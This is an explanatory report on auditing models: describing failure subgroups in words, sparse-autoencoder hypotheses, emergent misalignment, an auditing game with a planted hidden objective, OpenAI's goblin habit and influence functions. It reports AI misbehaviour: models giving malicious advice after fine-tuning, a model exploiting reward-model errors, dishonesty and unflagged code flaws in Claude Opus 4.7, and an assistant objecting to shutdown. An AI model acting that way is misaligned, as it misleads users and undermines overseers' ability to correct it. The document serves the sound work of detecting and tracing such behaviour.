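Zhang and colleagues also ran GH-ESD on older image classification tests. NICO++ contains objects in different surroundings, and the percentages in its column headings show how strongly objects and surroundings are linked. ViG-FACTS is a later version of FACTS that also uses information about which parts of an image the model relies on.

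| Method | Bird images | CelebA | NICO++ (75%) | NICO++ (90%) | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 100% | 90% | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| FACTS | 100% | 90% | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| ViG-FACTS | 100% | 100% | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| GH-ESD | 100% | 100% | 64% | 66% | 69% |

The bird images no longer distinguish between the better methods, at least in this version of the test. Konforti and colleagues got only 53% to 72% for Domino on bird images, depending on the classifier. This may be partly because they drew new validation images from the training set, where waterbirds on land are rare and so harder to find, instead of using the official ones. In the official images, the background is unrelated to the kind of bird. So scores from different papers are not comparable even when the dataset has the same name.

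High precision does not guarantee that a group will help fix the model. On CelebA, Domino and FACTS both scored 90% for precision, but when Zhang and colleagues used the groups to retrain the last layer of a classifier, accuracy on the worst group reached 82.7% with Domino's groups and only 60.0% with FACTS's. GH-ESD's groups gave 88.2%. On the bird images, the three methods were within two points of one another, about the size of the variation between runs.

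GESD is easier than a real audit in one important respect, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every model error outside the 42 defined groups with the correct answer. This prevents a method from losing points for finding a real weakness that nobody had labelled, as do the simulated models in the Domino benchmark. It also removes the scattered errors that a method would have to ignore in practice.

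The choice of groups may also favor GH-ESD. Hypotheses that the language model proposed from general knowledge scored 62% on their own, while those drawn from the images scored 21%. Most of GH-ESD's success therefore comes from weaknesses that a language model can propose from a task description. Since experts chose the groups in GESD, many are probably difficulties that a language model would also propose, such as partly hidden objects. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the method would find failures that neither the experts nor the language model would propose from general knowledge.

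## Language models that describe subgroups in words, 2022–2026

A cluster has no description until someone looks at its members and guesses what they share. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people often made different guesses about the same group. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to write the descriptions. An auditor can check a description such as "mentions a deadline" against any example, including those the model didn't use to write it.

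Most of the methods follow the same loop:

1. Choose two sets of examples, such as a model's failures and its successes.
2. Show a language model a few examples from each set and ask how the sets differ.
3. Have a model label fresh examples from both sets for each proposed property.
4. Test whether the property is significantly more common in one set than in the other.

The choice of the two sets depends on the question. For example, Bhalla and colleagues compared preferred with rejected responses, while Murray and colleagues' tracing tool, TURF, starts from responses that show an unwanted behavior.

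### Proposing and checking differences

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, introduced a method for proposing and testing descriptions of how two sets of texts differ. They gave the language model GPT-3 five texts from each set and asked it to complete a sentence about how the second set differed from the first. GPT-3 could read only a few texts at a time, so they repeated this with different samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then judged which text each description fitted better in 400 random pairs, with one text from each set. The system returned the five descriptions that separated the sets best.

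"Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language" (Zhong et al., 2022) tested its method on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described one of the classes. On its own, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 came close to the human description only 7% of the time. Fine-tuning it for the task and adding a second model to re-rank its descriptions raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 with the same additions reached 76%.

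The descriptions also exposed shortcuts. On a dataset of text messages, the system generated the hypothesis that spam contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then took ten of their own work messages that contained links and ran them through a classifier trained on the dataset. It labeled all ten as spam, but labeled none as spam after the links were removed. Ten messages is a small sample, but only the links changed, so this is direct evidence that the classifier relied on them.

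Two sets of texts usually differ in many ways, most of which may not interest the auditor. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They tested this on pairs of synthetic text collections with one relevant difference, such as topic, and a more obvious but irrelevant one, such as language. With both a goal and the checking step, GPT-4 found the relevant difference only 27% of the time. This fell to 15% without the goal and to 8% without the checking step.

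*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the loop to images. In its method, VisDiff, one model writes captions for 20 images from each set and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. CLIP then scores every image in both sets against each proposal. On the 50 hardest test pairs, such as people practicing yoga and people meditating in the mountains, the top description scored 61%, with half credit for partial matches. The best of the top five descriptions scored 80%.

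Dunlap and colleagues also tried subtracting one set's average embedding from the other's and describing the result in words, much as Domino does to name its groups. This method scored only 12% on the hard pairs. Subtraction works when one set has something extra, such as a drawing style, but the difference between "cat" and "dog" does not correspond to any concept.

The sets in that test were unusually clean, because every image matched its set's description. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the sets, the score for the top description fell from 63% to 49%. A model's failures and successes usually overlap even more than those mixed sets did.

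VisDiff still found a real but small weakness in two ResNet image classifiers. It compared the images that both had misclassified with those they had classified correctly, and generated the hypothesis that people interacting with objects were more common among the errors. Dunlap and colleagues then used an object detector to sort images by whether they showed people, and measured accuracy in the classes that had roughly equal numbers of images with and without people. This sorting did not depend on the classifiers' predictions, so it avoided the incomplete-group error. The smaller classifier's accuracy was 67.2% on images with people and 70.0% on images without them, and the larger one's was 68.8% and 72.3%.

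### Testing the difference between two rates

Suppose "mentions a deadline" is true of 120 of 400 failures and 60 of 400 successes. The rates are 30% and 15%, a difference of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{400} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.3 to 20.7 points. If deadlines were equally common in both sets, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tries. The result would easily survive a Bonferroni correction for 60 candidate descriptions.

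These rates do not show how often the model fails on prompts that mention a deadline, because the auditor chose equal numbers of failures and successes. If the model fails on 10% of all prompts, it fails on about 18% of those that mention a deadline and 8% of the rest.

Labelling errors usually make the difference look smaller. If the labeller recognizes a share *s* of the examples that have the property and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't, a true rate *p* appears as

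$$f + (s - f)\,p$$

The observed difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. With *s* = 80% and *f* = 10%, the labeller would on average report 124 failures and 82 successes instead of 120 and 60. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10.5, with a confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 16.5. With only 100 examples in each set, a 15-point gap would be statistically significant but a 10.5-point gap would not.

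This calculation assumes the labeller is equally accurate on both sets. If failures tend to be long and the labeller wrongly flags long texts more often, the calculation can exaggerate a gap or produce one that does not exist. In the 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues had crowdworkers check some of the differences their labelling model found. In the five examples they describe in detail, the model's estimate of the difference was 1.4 to 3 times the crowdworkers'. For instance, the model found that complaints about legroom were 38 points more common in reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary than in reviews of Air Canada itself, while the crowdworkers put the gap at 16 points.

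Crowdworkers' errors may explain part of the discrepancy, since they also shrink differences. But a search that keeps the descriptions with the largest reported gaps will also tend to select those where the labeller's errors exaggerate the gap. Testing on fresh examples does not help if the same model labels them. An auditor can instead have people label a random sample from each set and estimate *s* and *f* separately.

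Human checks are expensive, though. Zhong and colleagues' system produced 3,296 findings, and they spent about $1,500 to check 21 hand-picked ones. Thirteen of these passed a Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that limited the expected share of false findings to 10%. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also argues for generating many hypotheses automatically and formally testing all of them.

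### Vague and overlapping descriptions

People can interpret the same description differently. For example, annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive, so a gap in "offensive" texts may depend on who labels them. An auditor can make the description more precise after seeing which examples a labeller thinks fit it.

SemSlicer, the tool from Yang and colleagues, collects the examples in a dataset that meet a user's criterion. It turns the criterion into a yes/no question, which a person or GPT-4 can refine. GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller model uses these answers to label the rest. SemSlicer can include a comment that refers only to Saudi Arabia, which a keyword search for "Muslim" or "Islam" would miss.

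One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts related to gender and got many that only contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realized that the project was about power imbalances, changed the criterion, and agreed with most of the new results.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members. The best fully automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6% (F1 combines precision and recall), and human edits to the question raised this to 75.9%. They estimated that labelling 6,000 comments for one group cost at most $1.70 automatically and $9.56 with human edits, compared with $432 for crowdworkers.

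Even the automatic version identified all seven groups on which the tested classifiers did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. It was much less accurate on some rare groups, such as comments about men, which made up 2.5% of one dataset and had an F1 score of only 29.8%. Some of the errors may have been in the human labels, however. Yang and colleagues inspected 40 supposed false positives from four groups with low precision and judged that 24 did belong to those groups.

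Descriptions can also overlap. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system sometimes returned near-duplicates, such as one finding about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, addressed this by fitting several descriptions together. Each description φ is 1 if it is true of a text *x* and 0 if it is not, and each has a weight *w*:

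$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x)\Big)$$

If "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3, a sports text in another language is *e*<sup>8</sup> (about 3,000) times as likely as an English text that is not about sports. A second description that covers the same texts as the first adds little to such a model.

Because a sentence can't be adjusted gradually the way numerical weights can, Zhong and colleagues replace each description with a direction in embedding space and adjust that direction to fit the data. They then rank the texts by how well each one matches the direction, and a language model describes what the best matches have in common. They repeatedly remove the least useful description and look for a better one. Across five datasets with known topics, this method achieved an average F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for asking a language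 model to list topics. The method is slow because a model must check many descriptions against many texts. They also acknowledge that some redundant descriptions remain.

### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoder features

A language model that sees only a few examples is unlikely to identify a rare group, because a single example from the group gives it little reason to propose the shared property. If 1% of failures share a property, the chance that a random sample contains two or more of them is about 0.1% for a sample of five and 1.7% for a sample of 20. Larger samples help, but they cost more to process.

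Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, avoid this by searching for patterns before a language model reads anything. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of all the texts. It then fits a regression that uses the autoencoder's features to predict the outcome, such as whether the model failed. A penalty in the regression leaves only the number of features the user asked for. For each selected feature, a language model then reads texts in which it is strongly active and texts in which it is weakly active, and describes the difference.

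The description may not match the feature exactly. Let *Z* = 1 when the feature is active and *Ẑ* = 1 when the description is true, and let *S* be the resulting difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Movva and colleagues proved that

$$S(\hat Z) \;\ge\; S(Z) - \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\,\Pr[\hat Z=0])}$$

Precision is how often the feature is active when a text fits the description, and recall is how often a text fits the description when the feature is active. Suppose the failure rate is 30 points higher when a feature is active, the feature and the description each apply to 5% of texts, and precision and recall are both 90%. Then the failure rate must be at least 19.5 points higher for texts that fit the description. If precision and recall are only 70%, the formula does not guarantee any increase.

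Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with NLParam, which is Zhong and colleagues' 2024 method; HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model for hypotheses directly; and BERTopic, which clusters embeddings and names the clusters. Each method produced 20 hypotheses about what predicts each of three outcomes: clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of a speaker in the US Congress. The researchers counted a hypothesis as significant if it predicted the outcome on held-out texts after they controlled for the method's other hypotheses and corrected for multiple tests.

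| Method | Significant hypotheses (of 60) | F1 on five known Wikipedia topics | Cost, speeches | Time, speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.58 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.15 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.48 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.15 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more than HypotheSAEs, even though they used only 20,000 speeches and HypotheSAEs used 114,000, because they use a language model to check their hypotheses against every training text. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its most predictive hypotheses, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restated the rating.

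A regression on the whole dataset can still miss a pattern that holds only in a small part of the data or reverses direction between parts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for recorded attributes when selecting features. This helps only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a ready-made autoencoder instead of training one for each dataset. The language model Llama 3.3 70B reads each text, and the autoencoder converts Llama's internal activity into the strengths of about 61,500 features with written labels. The texts can come from any model or dataset because Llama only has to read them.

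Jiang and colleagues compare two datasets by finding the features whose frequencies differ most. They tested this method on responses from different chatbots, using a language model to check each proposed difference. The method found larger differences on average than two baselines in which a language model read the responses directly, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. The experiments mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen for its low cost, so a stronger language model might have found more.

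The features also reveal concepts that occur together unexpectedly often. For a pair of features *i* and *j*, Jiang and colleagues use normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

This measure is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together, even if they appear in only 1% of texts. Jiang and colleagues ignore pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". In one test, they added ten texts with a planted correlation, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The features revealed the planted correlations, whereas a language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

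In a sample of 10,000 demonstrations from Tülu 3's training data, the method linked mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in prompts to a feature for "hope" in responses, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data did not find the pattern.

Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tülu 3 had learned the phrase. The model even used it in answers to some coding questions, especially those with several parts and a named character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was built on the same pretrained model but with different post-training, never did. The demonstrations are therefore the likely cause, although Jiang and colleagues did not remove the phrase and retrain the model to confirm this.

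Several earlier studies had cast doubt on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and three colleagues, who also developed HypotheSAEs, reply that their features may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially useful for discovering unknown ones.

An autoencoder can reveal only concepts it learned from its training data. The one Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, about 4,000 of which have no label. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, which made the autoencoder, removed many harmful features before release. An auditor who relied on the labels could therefore miss some of the harmful content an audit is meant to find.

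## Small parts of the training data that changed language models, 2025–2026

Most of the methods so far look for examples that a model handles badly. From 2025, experiments with language models also raised the question of which part of the training data gave a model a tendency that it shows on many subjects. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars may start to recommend crimes. This is a training side effect, a change in behavior outside the domain the developers meant to teach. Developers who test a model only on the intended domain will miss it.

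### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including arguments that AI should enslave humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither of the two kinds of control data, secure code and insecure code in an educational setting, produced the effect. The educational control matters for auditing because a program that scans for security flaws would flag both this harmless dataset and the harmful one.

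*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice also causes it. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and then wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect datasets made it misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

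Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder to spot by reading. But part of the difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured emergent misalignment in four open models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice and, for comparison, on good advice in the same field. A language model then graded 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions.

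| Model | Misaligned answers, harmful medical data | Harmful legal data | Harmful security data | Highest rate with good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

A rate of 0.4% is one answer in 240, so the good advice had essentially no effect. The high rates come from questions likely to elicit this kind of answer, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

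The harmful datasets' creators had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. Checking examples one at a time for danger therefore did not prevent the effect.

Wang and colleagues investigated why training on bad medical advice would make a model malicious in general. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways. This would also fit the educational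 control, since a well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a student who asked for it.

A model can become misaligned without training on written demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned. An auditor who read only the prompts would have seen ordinary requests for advice, because the problem was in the scoring rule.

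The form of the data seems to matter as well as its subject. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features behind the misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. An audit that ranked training documents by how sinister they sound would therefore have prioritized documents that did not reliably cause misalignment.

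### How much of the data has to be bad

In these experiments the whole fine-tuning dataset was harmful, so there was no hidden subgroup to find. Wang and colleagues came closer to the auditing problem by mixing correct and incorrect answers in different proportions while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers (1,500 examples) contained subtly incorrect health advice, whereas with insecure code it appeared only at 75%.

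These shares are much larger than the 5% that Bhalla and colleagues needed to induce traits such as overconfidence, or the tiny share of identity prompts that confused Tülu 3. Malice may be harder to instil by accident than a verbal habit. But the mixing experiment kept the dataset the same size, so it can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number. If the number matters, 1,500 bad answers could harm a model even in a post-training set of two million, where they would make up less than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues say that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier studies of deliberate data poisoning changed models with much smaller shares.

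A model may also change internally before its measured behavior changes. When 5% of the data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero.

Later training can hide or undo the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code, and fewer than 200 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. A bad group of examples near the start of post-training might therefore leave little trace in the finished model, while the same group near the end could do more harm. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check the data near the end of training first.

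### Harmless examples with strange effects

In late 2025, Betley and colleagues reported experiments on what they called weird generalization, in which the individual training examples were innocuous, unlike insecure code. They fine-tuned a model on 208 outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on the modern names of the same birds did not have this effect.

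Another of their datasets contained 90 personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify him. Training on all of them gave the model a Hitler persona and made it broadly misaligned.

A reviewer who judged these examples one by one would have no reason to reject any of them. The methods that compare two sets of texts would do better, and might well describe the first dataset as "outdated bird names". Few auditors would then guess that training on old bird names changes which inventions a model describes as recent. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that looks unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers, so even a description like this may be unavailable.

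### A contest to find a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it for concerning behavior. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it, so they lacked the knowledge that researchers who build a dataset have about where to look when the model misbehaves.

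Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model went on to exploit others too, including ones that this training had never rewarded. To someone who doesn't know what the model was trained to do, each resulting behavior looks like an unrelated quirk, such as recommending bottled water too often.

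Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three identified the objective by finding the small set of documents that described the biases. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective. With only four teams, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the data, access to the model's internals, or skill. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that the audit took tens of researcher-hours.

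The game was easier than a real audit in one way, because some of the training documents stated the secret outright, and a team that found one could read what the model had learned. The documents behind a real side effect are unlikely to describe it, just as no document stated that training on old bird names produces a nineteenth-century persona.

Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, inspect its sparse autoencoder features and search the training data for documents close in meaning to a query. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the improvement could come from making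 more attempts, although the combined system still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

The data search and the interpretability tools were both key to the agent's success, so an outside auditor without them should expect a score below 42%. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated its score. Both the agent and the human teams knew there was a problem to find, whereas a developer auditing a new model does not know whether there is one.

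An auditor who has the models but not the data can still learn something by comparing the trained model with the version from before the training. Kocher and colleagues do this with logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token. For a text *x* and a token *v*, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

where FT is the fine-tuned model and B is the base model. They run both models on ordinary web text, note at each position which tokens fine-tuning has boosted most, and count how often each token makes the list. A model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes, for example, gives higher scores to "cake" even in text about something else.

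On models with planted biases like those in the auditing game, one pass of this method found tokens related to about a third of the biases. Someone still has to interpret these tokens, and they do not identify the responsible documents. The method also needs the logits of both models, which developers of closed models rarely share with outsiders. Planted behaviors may be unusually easy to detect this way, since narrow fine-tuning leaves a strong trace that weakens when developers mix in unrelated data. Kocher and colleagues still found more relevant tokens than an earlier method at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data.

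### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

None of these cases happened by accident. Two developers have described side effects that arose while they were training models for the public.

OpenAI found that its models had begun to mention goblins unusually often. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the level did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter for some months.

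Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and staff investigated again, this time dividing ChatGPT's responses by the personality setting the user had chosen. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which could explain some of this. To check whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Because the compared outputs answered the same task, a difference in subject can't explain the gap.

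The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 1% to 3%, a rate of 0.01% without them would rise to about 0.03%. That increase is easy to overlook in testing, but it adds up over the 97.5% of responses generated without the instructions.

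OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and developers reused some of those outputs as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on these demonstrations then used the words more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

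In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex.

There is good evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins. The evidence that the habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions is more circumstantial, because OpenAI reports no training run that differed only in this reward. The habit's persistence in GPT-5.5 supports the account, since a habit that depended on those instructions should have disappeared when they were removed.

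### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

The other case involves a more serious trait. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. The company left this training out of Opus 4.8.

The effects showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct it had seen in other recent models. However, Opus 4.8 earned much less, and Anthropic says it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents.

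| Effort setting | Final balance, Opus 4.7 | Final balance, Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

The table probably doesn't show exactly how much removing the training reduced profit. The two versions differ in other ways, and some of Opus 4.7's profit may have come from the dishonesty that Anthropic wanted to remove. The benefits of removing the training are also uncertain. Anthropic says in its announcement of Opus 4.8 that the model is about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, but it does not attribute this to removing the business training.

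Removing this training may also have hurt the model outside business. Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly suspects that the removal is the reason, since the training had taught the model to deal with hostile agents. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. If he is right, the same training taught both a defense and an unwanted habit, so deleting all of it weakened the defense too. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

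### Who noticed, and how

| Case | Who noticed the behavior | When | How they found the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | The researchers who fine-tuned the model | After fine-tuning | They had chosen the data, and compared it with control datasets |
| Auditing game | Three of four teams, which knew they were auditing the model | After training | They searched the model and its training data |
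| Goblins | Users and OpenAI staff | After release, over several versions | They split responses by personality setting, then compared rewards |
| Business training | Anthropic | In time to change Opus 4.8 | They monitored the effects of separate training environments |

In every case, people identified the data only after they had a finished model to examine, and no one predicted the behavior by reading the dataset in advance. Problems found this late can get into a later model's training data. OpenAI first measured its models' habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025 and still trained GPT-5.5 on data that contained it. A standard test of the models' abilities would not have shown anything wrong, so someone had to find the word odd enough to ask for a count.

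OpenAI and Anthropic also had records that helped them isolate the relevant data. OpenAI logged the personality setting, so it could split responses by that setting, which is the kind of search that Slice Finder automates. Anthropic could likewise remove its business training as a unit. If the playful examples had been unlabelled in one large set of demonstrations, no one could have calculated the 2.5% figure. Murray and colleagues faced this problem with Tülu 3, whose odd habits came from groups of prompts that no one had labelled.

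## Tracing an unwanted behavior back to the data, 2023–2026

Without records like those that helped OpenAI trace its goblins, an auditor has to work out from the data itself which examples taught a behavior. Retraining a model once without each of a million examples would take too much compute, so researchers use less intensive methods to find examples that may be responsible, and retrain only to check the most likely ones.

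### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled it up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. For a training example *z*, the score is

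$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, ℒ is the loss on the example, and *f* is the behavior of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular response. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. From right to left, the gradient of the loss and the minus sign together give the direction in which training on the example pushes the parameters. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ turns that push into an estimate of how far the parameters would move, and the gradient of *f* converts the movement into a change in behavior. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behavior.

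*H* is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises as the parameters move. Suppose an example pushes equally hard on two parameters that do not interact. The first has a curvature of 10 because many other examples depend on it, while the second has a curvature of 0.1. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides each push by its parameter's curvature, so the second parameter moves 100 times as far as the first. Without this step, the two pushes would count equally in the score.

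The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model, so nobody can compute it in full. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices. Even so, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) puts the extra storage at about 5.25 times that of the original weights in a model's feed-forward layers. The auditor also needs a gradient for every training example considered, and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

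"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023) includes a test case in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. An auditor who searched for the response's wording would probably have missed that scene.

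The formula assumes that training has settled on a single best solution, which is rarely true of a neural network. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against a more local measure of how the finished model would shift if the example had more weight and the model stayed close to its current state. They did not test how well this predicts the result of a full retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning runs that may not have converged, and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behavior.

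### From single examples to groups

Explaining a behavior from a list of influential examples requires working out what the examples have in common. Individual scores can also be misleading. If 250 examples together produce the same behavior, removing one changes almost nothing because the other 249 remain, so each might have a low score even though the group is responsible.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether adding up the scores solves this. For most measures of behavior, a group's predicted effect is the sum of its members' scores, but that sum can be far too small. For example, a model might learn a single number, the average of 100 training examples, of which 50 are 0 and 50 are 1. The formula predicts that removing one of the 1s will lower the average by 0.005, which is almost exactly right. Adding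 50 such predictions gives a fall of 0.25, but removing all the 1s actually lowers the average by 0.5. The sum is too small because the formula keeps the curvature fixed even though half the data behind it is gone.

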